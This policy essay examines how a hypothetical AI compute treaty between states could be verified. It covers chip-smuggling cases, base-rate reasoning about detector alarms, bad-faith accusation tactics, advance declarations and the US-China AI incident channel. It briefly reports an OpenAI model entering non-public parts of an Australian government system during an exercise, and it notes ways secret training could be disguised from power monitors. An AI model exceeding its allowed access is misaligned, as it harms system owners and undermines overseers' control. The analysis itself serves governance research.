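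On August 24, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro, with illegally exporting servers containing B300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to China. AP reports that 74 servers allegedly reached China and that another 56 never left Taiwan. Of the 74, the defendants allegedly sent 50 through Indonesia, 16 straight to China and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Prosecutors accuse some of the defendants of setting up a company in Japan, building fake websites and falsifying information.

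Nvidia's sales were supposed to go through strict review, and staff had to visit any customer ordering more than eight such servers. Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorized the release of the chips. If they are right, the review failed because of someone responsible for approving the sale. Nvidia promised to work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its cooperation with investigators led to the arrests of its two former employees, but Singapore's police describe the company differently.

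### The American cases

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* summarizes five federal prosecutions with 14 defendants. Many of the alleged methods made a sale look normal. In a Tampa case, the listed buyer was a real estate company that had never completed a property deal. In a Los Angeles case, shipments left the United States with apparently valid papers and labels for Malaysia or Singapore, destinations that required no license at the time. Prosecutors in Houston allege that Nvidia's markings were removed at a warehouse and the goods relabeled with an invented brand, SANDKYAN.

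The largest of the alleged deceptions concerns servers made by Super Micro. In August 2025, the company's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the staff had seen non-working dummies because the real servers had already gone to China. One auditor was allegedly away at the time, in lodgings with a buyer. The indictment also describes a recording of people using a hair dryer to loosen and swap serial-number stickers before a US Commerce Department inspection that December.

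Prosecutors say that one of them was Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, and that he also posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts under an agreement dated November 12, 2026, and must testify if prosecutors ask him to. His plea admits those four offenses, but not necessarily every detail in the indictment. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. A third defendant remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia in the case.

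The five prosecutions have led to guilty pleas and judgments, but also to a ruling that excluded key evidence. The evidence of diversion is therefore stronger for conduct that defendants have admitted than for routes and quantities that prosecutors have only alleged.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licenses unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. An accurately documented shipment to Malaysia could be legal without a license under the old rule but illegal under the new one. Anyone using older trade figures as evidence of violations has to know which rule applied when each shipment left.

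### What the trade totals missed

Nvidia's Singapore billings, which critics treated as evidence of smuggling, would have looked much the same without any smuggling. They may not have included the chips in the servers at issue in the criminal cases. Dell, Super Micro and Asus supplied those servers, and Nvidia would normally have billed the server makers for the chips. If so, Nvidia's accounts would list the chips under the server makers' billing addresses, which could be in the United States or Taiwan.

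But the government's explanation, including the 1% figure, did not rule out smuggling through Singapore. It concerned Nvidia's revenue, while the tip that led to the first charges was about particular servers. Eight days before the arrests, Tan See Leng had told Parliament that the authorities were still examining the matter and would investigate companies that used deception to avoid export controls.

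Trade totals are also too coarse to reveal some quantities of chips that could matter under an AI agreement. If each of the 917 servers in Shi's case held eight chips, a common design, they held about 7,300 chips. That is less than 0.04% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, too small a share to show up in a statistic rounded to the nearest percent. Yet at the speed assumed for the reference rule, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days.

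Investigators made progress when they had more specific leads, such as an anonymous tip, a buyer's statements to a supplier, a recording or a defendant who agreed to cooperate. Physical inspection helped less than one might expect. If the American indictment is accurate, a team counted more than two thousand servers in person and still got a false total. A treaty's chip register would face the same tricks with dummy machines and stickers, so inspectors would need to test whether the machines work and whether their identities are genuine.

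Governments still make broad accusations based on trade patterns. In August 2026 a report by a White House office flagged more than 40 economies for illegal transshipment, which means using a third country to disguise where goods come from. The report concerned tariffs, not chips. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on Impact of and Enforcement Measures* (2026), the White House report put Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates in a group called "Small, Opportunistic Chinese Targets". The next day Singapore charged a company and three people over false declarations of where bedding and other goods came from. As with Nvidia's chips, specific offenses do not show that the country's trade as a whole is suspect.

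The innocent explanation for Iraq's purchase of aluminum tubes turned out to be the best one. In Southeast Asia, the innocent explanation for a national chip sales total was probably correct, but it was little help in judging the individual purchases that later led to charges. A government that answers an accusation with totals should therefore expect honest critics to ask about individual shipments too.

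### How a treaty dispute would differ

The Southeast Asian cases concern export controls, which the United States imposed under its own law. China never agreed to these controls, so a Chinese company that obtained Nvidia's chips did not break any commitment its government had made to the United States. Prosecutors have charged companies and individuals rather than states. An AI agreement would differ because the accused government would have accepted the rule it was accused of breaking.

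Prosecutors can also seize records, freeze a house and offer a defendant a lighter sentence for testimony, which a treaty partner usually can't do. Even so, these cases have moved slowly. American officials began looking at Megaspeed in 2024, Singapore's inquiry into the company is almost two years old, and Liaw's next court date is in 2027. A treaty dispute over a training run would need a much quicker answer.

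Chips for a treaty party may also pass through countries that have not joined the treaty. Singapore had a long record of working with American law enforcement but still struggled to get information. If Aland and Borland were the only parties to an agreement, Malaysia would have no duty under it to help either trace a shipment. Aland could then present Malaysia's silence as a sign that Borland was hiding something.

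None of the evidence in these cases shows that the accusations were pretextual. Washington had something to gain from them, since publicity about smuggling helps to justify tighter controls. The Commerce Department announced its new license rule on the same day that it and the Justice Department released details of the Megaspeed inquiry. But a government that sincerely believed it had found smuggling would also tighten its controls. Singapore had little reason to invent offenses that embarrassed its own business center, and it did not charge Alice Huang when the evidence was insufficient.

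The criminal cases are also a poor guide to how often a suspicious purchase is innocent, because investigators seldom publish the cases they drop. A buyer with odd invoices or a sudden large order who was running an ordinary cloud business would rarely appear in the public record.

Possessing chips would not violate the reference rule. Even if a court found that all 917 servers had reached a laboratory in Borland, Aland would still have to show that the laboratory had used them for an undeclared run above the threshold.

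## How much does one suspicious signal prove?

Suppose Aland's inspectors do get their instruments into Borland's data centers, and one instrument raises an alarm. How much the alarm proves depends on the detector's accuracy and on how common cheating is. If cheating is rare, most alarms are false even when the detector seldom makes mistakes, because it checks far more innocent sites than guilty ones.

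### A thousand sites

Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 sites, and only one is secretly training a model that its owner should have declared. Inspectors test each site once, with a detector as accurate as the one Rahman and Tajdari built, which caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

The detector flags about 31 of the 999 honest sites and almost certainly flags the cheat too. The inspectors then have about 32 suspicious sites, each with about a 3% chance of being the cheat. An official could truthfully say that the detector is 98% accurate, and many listeners would conclude that a flagged site is 98% likely to be guilty. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* warns against this confusion between a test's accuracy and the probability of the event it tests for.

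The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applied to accusations under arms treaties. In terms of odds it reads:

odds of cheating after a flag = odds before × (chance of a flag if cheating ÷ chance of a flag if honest)

Here the odds of cheating before the test are 1 to 999, and the fraction in brackets is 0.989 ÷ 0.0306, or about 32. One flag raises the odds to about 32 to 999. A second flag multiplies them by 32 again, which makes the chance of cheating about 51%, and a third raises it to about 97%. These figures hold only if the tests' errors are independent of each other.

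The starting odds that a site is cheating matter as much as the detector, and nobody has measured them. A government that already thought one site in ten was cheating would, after a single flag, put the chance that the flagged site was cheating at 78%. A government that thought one in 10,000 was cheating would put it at 0.3%. O'Neill points out that both would be reasoning consistently, since experience of a rival's conduct is a legitimate reason to trust or distrust that rival.

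He also shows that a better detector can produce less convincing alarms, because it deters cheating and so makes guilt less likely before any alarm is raised. In his model, a state knows how good the test is when it decides whether to cheat. If the test flags 30% of violations and 20% of innocent conduct, the state cheats about 53% of the time, and a flag means a 63% chance of guilt. If a better test flags 76% of violations and 10% of innocent conduct, the state cheats only 12% of the time, and a flag means a 50% chance of guilt. The numbers are illustrative, but they weaken the argument that an alarm must be right because the monitoring system is excellent.

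### Why a second flag may add little

The jump from 3% to 51% holds only if an honest site flagged once is no more likely than any other honest site to be flagged again. In practice it probably is more likely, because a detector that mistakes a site's ordinary workload for training on Monday will tend to make the same mistake on Tuesday. The table shows how much this matters for the 1,000 sites.

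| Flags in a row | Chance of cheating if errors are independent | If half the false alarms recur each time | If all of them recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Two | 51% | 6% | 3% |
| Three | 97% | 11% | 3% |

Kimpson's monitor is an extreme example. Its reference recordings left out idle time, and that single omission caused near-constant alarms when the monitor was used on idle time. Almost all the readings during that time were suspicious, but they amounted to only four separate alarms.

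Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe other innocent causes that could persist. Their detector looks for the regular rhythm of training in a building's power use, so it responds to any load with a similar rhythm. Servers that only process prompts might produce one, and so might large batches of inference. On one Nvidia A100, the chip's own power controls produced a regular oscillation whenever the load varied. The researchers warn that false alarms at a real site could be correlated for weeks. They suggest keeping a list of known false sources for each site, as physicists do when searching for gravitational waves. However, an operator who knew the list could adjust secret training to match something on it.

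A second instrument doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Gargiulo and Kulp note that a probe on a chip's power cable measures signals similar to those the chip's built-in counters rely on. An innocent job with an unusual power pattern could therefore look suspicious on both. Customer records would be a better second source, because errors in them would have little to do with electricity.

Seismologists had the same problem monitoring a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The hot rock beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the colder rock beneath the main Soviet site transmits it well. Analysts who applied a formula based on Nevada tests to Soviet ones overestimated the size of the Soviet explosions, and more seismic stations would not have corrected the error. Combining three independent methods could reduce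 the random uncertainty from a factor of 2 to about 1.5, but only calibration at the Soviet site could remove an error that all three shared.

In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a likely violation of the treaty's limit. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the limit. The same methods put about as many American tests above it. Even if both countries had complied, random error would produce some such results, because about half of the tests conducted exactly at the limit would appear to exceed it. The debate ended in September 1990, when the Senate approved the treaty unanimously, as van der Vink and Paine recount.

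### Laboratory error rates may not hold in the field

The 3.06% false-positive rate comes from a mixture of jobs that the researchers chose, and a real data center runs a different mixture. The rate also applies to 30-second stretches of readings, not to whole sites. If the true false-positive rate for honest sites were 10%, a single flag would mean a 1% chance of cheating, compared with about 50% if the rate were 0.1%.

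*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, no published study had measured false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Later studies have supplied some figures, but only from single machines or simulations. Kimpson and colleagues simulated both the data center and the meter, and had not checked their model of inference against real measurements. They accept that their false-alarm rate is guaranteed only if real sites resemble the simulated ones. Inspectors could instead calibrate the detector on a site's own power readings, but they would need readings taken when they knew no training was running.

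Even a correct false-alarm rate can mislead if its unit isn't stated. Kimpson and colleagues set their detector to raise false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. A day has 288 such periods, so an honest site would produce about three false alarms a day. Another method they describe, which combines a day's readings into one decision, wrongly flagged only three of 2,000 simulated honest sites. With the same meter and data, an accuser could choose the first method to get alarms or the second to get reliable evidence.

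### How a bad-faith accuser can use weak evidence

O'Neill observes that some opponents of arms control hoped to weaken agreements. An accuser with that aim often doesn't need to invent readings, because selecting real ones is enough.

| What the accuser does | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Searches many sites and presents the worst | How many sites did you examine before choosing this one? |
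| Reports the flags and omits the clear results | What did every test of this site show? |
| Sets the detector to flag almost anything | Who chose the threshold, when, and how many innocent sites would it flag? |
| Counts one source twice | Could a single innocent cause explain all of these signals? |
| Withholds the data as secret | Which experts outside your government have checked the data? |

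Searching many sites is the hardest of these to notice. Suppose all 1,000 sites are honest and Aland tests each one twice, with independent errors. The chance that at least one site fails both tests is about 61%. If one does, Aland can announce that the odds of an honest site failing both tests are less than one in a thousand. That figure applies to a site chosen in advance, but Aland chose this one because it had failed both tests.

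Omitting results that clear a site can reverse the meaning of the evidence. A negative result from this detector is strong evidence of innocence, since it misses only 1.1% of ordinary training. If a site is flagged once and cleared once, and the errors are independent, the chance that it is cheating falls to about 1 in 2,700, lower than before anyone tested it. An accuser who mentions only the flag makes the chance look like 1 in 32. But the negative result would count for much less if the operator had paused or disguised the training. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught only 43% of the best-disguised training.

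Double counting often happens as evidence passes between institutions. An intelligence agency may share one power reading with an ally, whose officials describe it to a newspaper. The public then hears of three sources. Anyone who treats them as three independent flags will think the chance of cheating is 97% when it is still 3%.

Secrecy is harder to judge because honest accusers also have sources to protect. Daley suggests that a jointly trusted panel could handle sensitive tests of a monitoring system, keeping the methods secret but publishing its conclusions and their range of uncertainty. A similar panel could examine the data behind an accusation. Without one, the accuser can at least disclose how many sites it searched and what false-positive rate it assumed, since neither figure is likely to identify a source.

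A government acting in good faith may make any of these mistakes, and monitors are supposed to search many sites. The questions therefore test the evidence more than the motive, although a refusal to answer even the harmless ones is a reason for suspicion. The questions also need an audience that can judge the answers. SIPRI doubted that most people would ever be able to judge monitoring technology for themselves, even if they had all the information.

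### Where to set the threshold

Moving a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict setting catches 90% of violations and flags 0.5% of honest sites, while a loose one catches 99.9% and flags 15%. Among the 1,000 sites, the strict setting produces about five false alarms and has a 10% chance of missing the cheat. The loose setting produces about 150 false alarms and has a 0.1% chance of missing it.

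A detection rate means little without a false-positive rate because, as O'Neill notes, a detector could achieve a perfect detection rate by flagging everything. In 1979 the American defense secretary, Harold Brown, described an intelligence rating system in which "high confidence" meant a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation, but the rating did not cover false alarms.

The best setting depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a state has cheated, F the harm from accusing it if it is innocent, and M the harm from leaving a real violation unchallenged. In a simplified version of O'Neill's rule, a government that cares about the truth should accuse only if

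p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose Aland is behind in AI and fears a surprise, so it sets F at 1 and M at 4. It should accuse once p exceeds 20%. Borland owns most of the monitored sites and would suffer most of the false alarms. If it sets F at 4 and M at 1, it will want p to exceed 80% before anyone accuses. After two independent flags, when p is 51%, the two governments will disagree about whether to accuse even if they agree on every fact.

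Wanting a sensitive threshold is not a sign of bad faith. Lowering the threshold after seeing the readings is more suspicious, because the accuser then knows which sites the change will flag.

### Grounds for an inquiry and grounds for a finding

A 3% chance of a violation can justify a response because a secret training run could be very dangerous, just as people rightly respond to fire alarms even though most are false. Which response it justifies depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that missing a violation would do 100 units of harm and that asking an innocent operator for its records would do 1. An inquiry is then worthwhile if the probability of a violation exceeds about 1%, so a single flag is enough. If a wrongful finding of guilt would also do 100 units of harm, because it could bring sanctions or end the agreement, a finding requires a probability above 50%.

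The gravity of a violation is a reason to investigate quickly, but it does not make the violation more likely to have happened. If the violation would be catastrophic, with M at 10,000, the rule appears to justify a finding even at 3%. But the rule compares accusing only with doing nothing, and a government can also ask questions. Checking all 32 flagged sites would probably identify the cheat without punishing 31 innocent operators. If the training might finish before the checks did, the parties could pause work at those sites until then. That would be expensive for the innocent operators, but nobody would have to declare them guilty.

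Inquiries also stop being worthwhile if there are too many false alarms. Scientific American cites a rough calculation that mass screening for terrorist plots could produce tens of millions of false alarms for every real threat. A ratio of 31 to one is manageable by comparison, especially if inspectors begin with records and visit only the sites they can't clear that way. But each request to an innocent operator still reveals something about its business, so an accuser who cares more about espionage than compliance has a reason to keep the threshold for inquiries low.

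## Would declaring AI activity in advance prevent suspicion?

Advance declarations would prevent much of the mistaken suspicion about sites that a rival can see, if they are compulsory and someone checks a sample of the entries. They would do less to restrain a government that wants a dispute, and any errors in them would give that government something new to complain about.

The reference rule does not cover Borland's coding assistant, so Borland rightly declared nothing. Under a wider duty to declare, Borland would have listed the site in January, with its location, chip count and main use. Analysts who saw the building in March could have looked up the coordinates and found the entry. They would not know whether the entry was true, but the building's existence would need no explanation. If they found no entry, Aland could ask specifically what the 14-megawatt data center at those coordinates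 was and why it was not on the list.

### What a match is worth

In the example of 1,000 monitored sites, a detector flagged 31 honest sites and one cheat. Suppose that 80% of the flagged honest sites have an advance declaration that accounts for their activity, and the cheat has none. That leaves about six honest sites and the cheat unexplained. Inspectors then have about seven sites to visit instead of 32, and the chance that any one of them is the cheat rises from 3% to about 14%.

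A competent cheat would file a false entry. If the cheat has a 50% chance of producing a plausible one, a flagged site with no matching entry has about a 7% chance of being the cheat's, and a site with a matching entry still has a 2% chance. If cheats can produce plausible entries as often as honest operators do, a match doesn't help inspectors tell them apart, and the chance returns to 3% for every flagged site. How useful declarations are therefore depends on how hard it is to file a false one and keep it believable.

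Lying is harder in an advance declaration because the state does not yet know which sites its rival will notice or what the instruments will show. If it falsely describes a training site as a chat service for local users, later meter readings may show a load that never falls at night. A state that waits until it is accused can see the evidence first and choose a story that fits, so outsiders have less reason to believe its explanation, even if it is true.

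The notice also has to reach the people who read the instruments. In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway and passed a warning up to Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated. The rocket was scientific, and Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

### Explosions, chemicals and military exercises

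The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 deals with a problem much like Aland's, because a large mining blast can resemble a small nuclear test. Under Part III of its Protocol, each party "shall, on a voluntary basis" give notice of big chemical explosions, including the place, time, amount and type of explosive, layout and purpose. Because notice is voluntary, failing to give it doesn't breach the treaty and is only weak evidence that a blast was nuclear.

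The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires parties to declare their chemical weapons and their civilian production of chemicals that could be used to make them. The Vienna Document, a political agreement among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, requires notice of large military exercises in its current version, which dates from 2011.

| What states declare | Threshold | Deadline |
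|---|---|---|
| Chemical explosions (test ban treaty) | 300 tonnes of TNT equivalent in a single explosion | In advance if possible |
| Chemical weapons (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Any amount | 30 days after the Convention takes effect for the state |
| Civilian use of the more dangerous industrial chemicals (same) | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Plans 60 days before the year begins, results within 90 days of its end |
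| Military exercises (Vienna Document) | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks or certain numbers of other weapons | 42 days ahead |

The test ban treaty is not in force, so its notices have no compliance record. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a mixed record. The United States submitted its first industry declaration in 2000, about three years late, and the Convention survived the delay. Exporters' and importers' figures for the same chemicals often differ, sometimes because a shipment left in December and arrived in January.

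Declarations of weapons have produced more serious problems. After the fall of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, Libya's new government found and declared chemical munitions that he had left out of his declaration. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors soon began questioning its declaration. By 2024 they had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. Syria kept amending its account, which let it look cooperative while withholding a full answer.

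The Vienna Document's thresholds have caused disputes. It requires states to invite observers to exercises of 13,000 troops or more. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced that their Zapad exercise would involve about 12,700. Western officials put the number several times higher, partly because they counted exercises elsewhere that Moscow treated as separate. Borland could similarly argue that a training run it had split among three sites was three separate runs.

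The Vienna Document also exempts exercises from advance notice if the troops themselves receive none. Russia held a surprise exercise with about 150,000 troops in February 2014, while its forces were seizing Crimea. An AI agreement with an exemption for urgent or unplanned training would invite similar use.

### A sample declaration

An AI declaration could cover sites, chip counts, power capacity, planned large runs, outages and chip transfers. The sample below shows what Borland might file on March 1 for two sites, covering April to June. The numbers are invented but use the same assumptions about chip speed and power as the earlier examples.

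| Item | Site 3 | Site 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates and building plan | Coordinates and building plan |
| AI chips installed | 24,000, within 2% | 10,000, within 2% |
| Power for computers | 34 megawatts | 14 megawatts |
| Main use | Training and experiments | Inference for a coding assistant |
| Planned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | One, starting May 10–24, using 3–6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | None |
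| Other training | Experiments, each below 10²³ FLOP | Fine-tuning, at most 2% of chip time |
| Planned outages | None | May 6–9, substation work |
| Chip transfers | 1,200 chips to Site 14 in June | 1,200 chips from Site 3 in June |

Aland can roughly check the power and chip entries against the cooling equipment it sees. Each transfer appears twice, so a mistake at one end shows up as a mismatch. The outage entry explains in advance why a site will go dark. Borland could report unplanned faults within a day.

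The limit on fine-tuning addresses Aland's original worry. At 2% of chip time, Site 14 could do about 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training in three months, which is below the threshold even if all of it went into one model. Inspectors cannot verify the 2% figure by satellite, so they would need access or technical proof. The declaration mainly helps by giving them a specific claim to test.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for the ranges. Under it, states declare only which band a plant's production of certain widely traded chemicals falls into, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes or 1,000 to 10,000. Declaring a band for a planned training run would warn a rival without revealing the exact design.

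### What companies already have to report

Several governments have required AI developers to report to them, but not to a foreign rival. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will be crossed. The developer may argue that its model does not pose the risks the law targets, but it must still notify the Commission.

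Ten thousand chips at the speed assumed here would take 29 days to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that waited until then and used its full two weeks would notify the Commission 43 days after the run began. The phrase about learning that the condition will be met is therefore essential, because a developer usually plans a run's size before starting. Ten thousand chips would cross the reference rule's lower threshold in under three days, and a deadline counted from the crossing would be of little use to Aland.

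A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, came closer to the sample declaration. It required companies to report current and planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the location and total computing power of very large clusters. Such rules show that companies can supply most of the information in an AI declaration, but not that governments would share it with each other.

### The US-China incident channel

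The United States and China have agreed to a narrower measure, a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The arrangement ended with the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue in May 2026.

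Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced the channel. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) describes it in one sentence, which says the two countries agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents." The document also schedules the next exchange of the dialogue for November.

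ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages. The White House used almost the same words as the Chinese text, but wrote "super intelligence" instead of "AI" and "by November" instead of "in November." The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

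On November 10 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel more fully. Either country would use it to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

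The White House had not defined what counts as an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, although American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by November 17 neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

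An incident from June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Because the model was American and the system belonged to a third country, Washington and Beijing could reasonably disagree about whether Washington owed Beijing an alert. A California law signed in 2025 was more specific. It listed the kinds of critical safety incident that developers had to report and gave them 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger.

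The November exchange produced statements of principle but no published procedure for the channel. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 would advance the dialogue, and the governments had announced no separate date. After the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi favored at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. The next day, Bessent described the understanding on military decisions in the interview that Lawder and Chiacu covered. None of the three accounts mentions an operating channel, an exchange of testing methods or a definition of an incident.

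The US government may not want the dialogue to go much further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that it must not "drift toward global governance," as Stan reports. A duty to declare data centers and planned training runs would probably count as such a drift.

The channel therefore does not replace a declaration. Neither government has to list its sites, chips or planned runs, and a busy new data center does not count as an incident. Even so, a government that reports its own model's intrusion before the victim traces it will be more believable when it calls the intrusion an accident. A line to known officials would also let an honest Aland ask about a building before making an accusation, if both sides agreed to use the line that way.

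### What a declaration gives away

A list of data centers would show a rival what to spy on, hack or strike with missiles. A schedule of training runs may reveal when a laboratory expects its next model, and a run's size may reveal how much the laboratory is willing to commit to it. A state that is behind may not want its rival to know how far behind it is.

The objection is weaker for large buildings, which satellites can usually find anyway, than for chip counts and plans. Declaring ranges instead of exact details helps with both chip counts and plans. States could also use a confidential deposit. Borland would seal its full declaration and leave it with a neutral body, or publish only a cryptographic commitment to it, which is a short code that fixes the contents without revealing them. If Aland later asked about Site 14, Borland would open that entry and leave the rest sealed. Sébastien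 Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar scheme for nuclear declarations in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019).

A sealed entry keeps the advantage of timing, because Borland wrote it before knowing what Aland would find. But Aland's analysts can no longer look up a building without asking Borland, and Borland learns from each question what Aland has noticed. The rules would also have to allow only one deposit per site in each period. Otherwise, Borland could seal ten different stories and open whichever fitted the evidence.

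A reasonable compromise would be to share the list of large sites openly and seal the details of what each one is doing. Each side would still have to openly declare planned runs above the threshold, at least as ranges, because the purpose of the reference rule is to warn the other side about them.

### Omissions and honest mistakes

If a state must file a complete list, omitting an item is a violation even if the item itself was permitted. An accuser who could not show that a data center was training a model might easily show that it was missing from the list.

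The United States used Iraq's 2002 weapons declaration as grounds for a new accusation. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq 30 days to file a full account of its weapons programs. The council warned that false statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach. Iraq filed about 12,000 pages. On December 19, Colin Powell announced that the omissions amounted to another material breach. A State Department list of omissions published that day included Iraq's supposed efforts to buy uranium from Niger. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that part of the evidence for those efforts consisted of forged documents.

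Honest errors would be common too, and a government looking for a pretext would need only one that sounded bad. Suppose Borland declares 500 sites every quarter, with ten entries for each, and gets 1% of the entries wrong. It would make 50 mistakes a quarter, or 200 a year. These would come from typing errors, chips in transit, broken chips that one clerk counted and another did not, or a company that misunderstood the form.

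A correction period is the simplest remedy. The parties could agree that a state may amend any entry without penalty within, say, 30 days of filing, if nobody has asked about it yet. Without this condition, a cheat could leave a site off the list and add it only when caught. A state would have to explain any mistake found after a question, but a single mistake would not count as a breach. Repeated amendments after questions, as in Syria's case, would justify closer inspection.

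Tolerances are harder to set, because a small error can hide a large run. If Borland owns a million chips and its declaration is allowed to be off by 5%, it could hide 50,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours.

| Tolerance on a million chips | Chips it could hide | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months |
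| 0.1% | 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |

A tolerance of 1% on the national total is thus useless with the lower threshold, but may work with the higher one. It would also help to allow small errors at each site while holding the national total to a stricter limit, since honest errors partly cancel out and deliberate ones need not. But clerks omit new sites more often than they list nonexistent ones, so even honest totals would probably be somewhat low.

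Estimates of a run's size need the same care. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers choose their own estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. With a similar margin under the reference rule, an honest developer who expected to use 8 × 10²³ FLOP would know to declare the run, because the true figure might exceed 10²⁴. Unnecessary declarations do little harm, and the agreement could state that filing one is not an admission that the rule applied.

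### False declarations

A state can also use a declaration to hide a violation. In February 2022, Russian troops were in Belarus for an exercise that the Belarusian government described as too small to require notice under the Vienna Document. Ukraine used the Document's procedures to demand an explanation of the build-up and got no satisfactory answer. On February 24, some of those troops invaded Ukraine. A rival that had believed they were there only for an exercise would have been badly wrong, and a state could mislead inspectors in the same way by declaring prohibited AI work as "inference".

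A false declaration gives inspectors a specific claim to disprove. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The Agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times, which contradicted the declaration. Without a declaration to compare them with, the samples would have shown only that North Korea had handled plutonium, which it admitted.

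That worked because inspectors could take samples. If nobody can visit Site 14 or test Borland's figures, Borland risks little by filing a false entry, which may calm suspicions that were justified. Even rare random checks would increase the risk. If inspectors tested 5% of entries each quarter, chosen at random after filing, a false entry that Borland repeated for two years would have about a one in three chance of being selected. The test would also have to be good enough to show that the entry was false.

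If Aland's government had already decided to quit the treaty, declarations would not change its mind. It could ignore Borland's entry for Site 14 or call it a lie. But if the entry was open to other governments, they could read it on the day of the accusation, see when Borland had filed it, and ask Aland why it had not requested a check.

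## Can states agree in advance on which innocent explanations to accept?

States have agreed in advance on innocent explanations involving earthquakes and industrial chemicals, and in 2001 they came close to doing so for disease outbreaks. These agreements work best where someone can measure the difference between the innocent activity and the banned one. A list of accepted explanations for AI activity could settle many honest suspicions within weeks, if it specified the evidence each explanation requires. Without an agreed standard, Borland can truthfully declare that its data center runs a coding assistant, and Aland can reject the evidence as insufficient without having to say what evidence it would accept.

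### The five parts of a category

A benign-explanation category is a class of innocent activity that the parties agree in advance to accept as explaining a suspicious sign, if the accused state supplies stated evidence. It needs five parts, which the testing of a new data center's cooling can illustrate:

- The sign that the category explains, such as heat and moving fans at a building with no declared chips. "Unusual activity" would be too broad.
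- The evidence that supports the explanation, such as a test schedule and a hire contract for the heaters.
- The evidence that defeats it, such as heat that continues a month after the scheduled end of the test.
- The time the accused state has to reply.
- The effect, which should be a presumption of innocence that later evidence can overturn.

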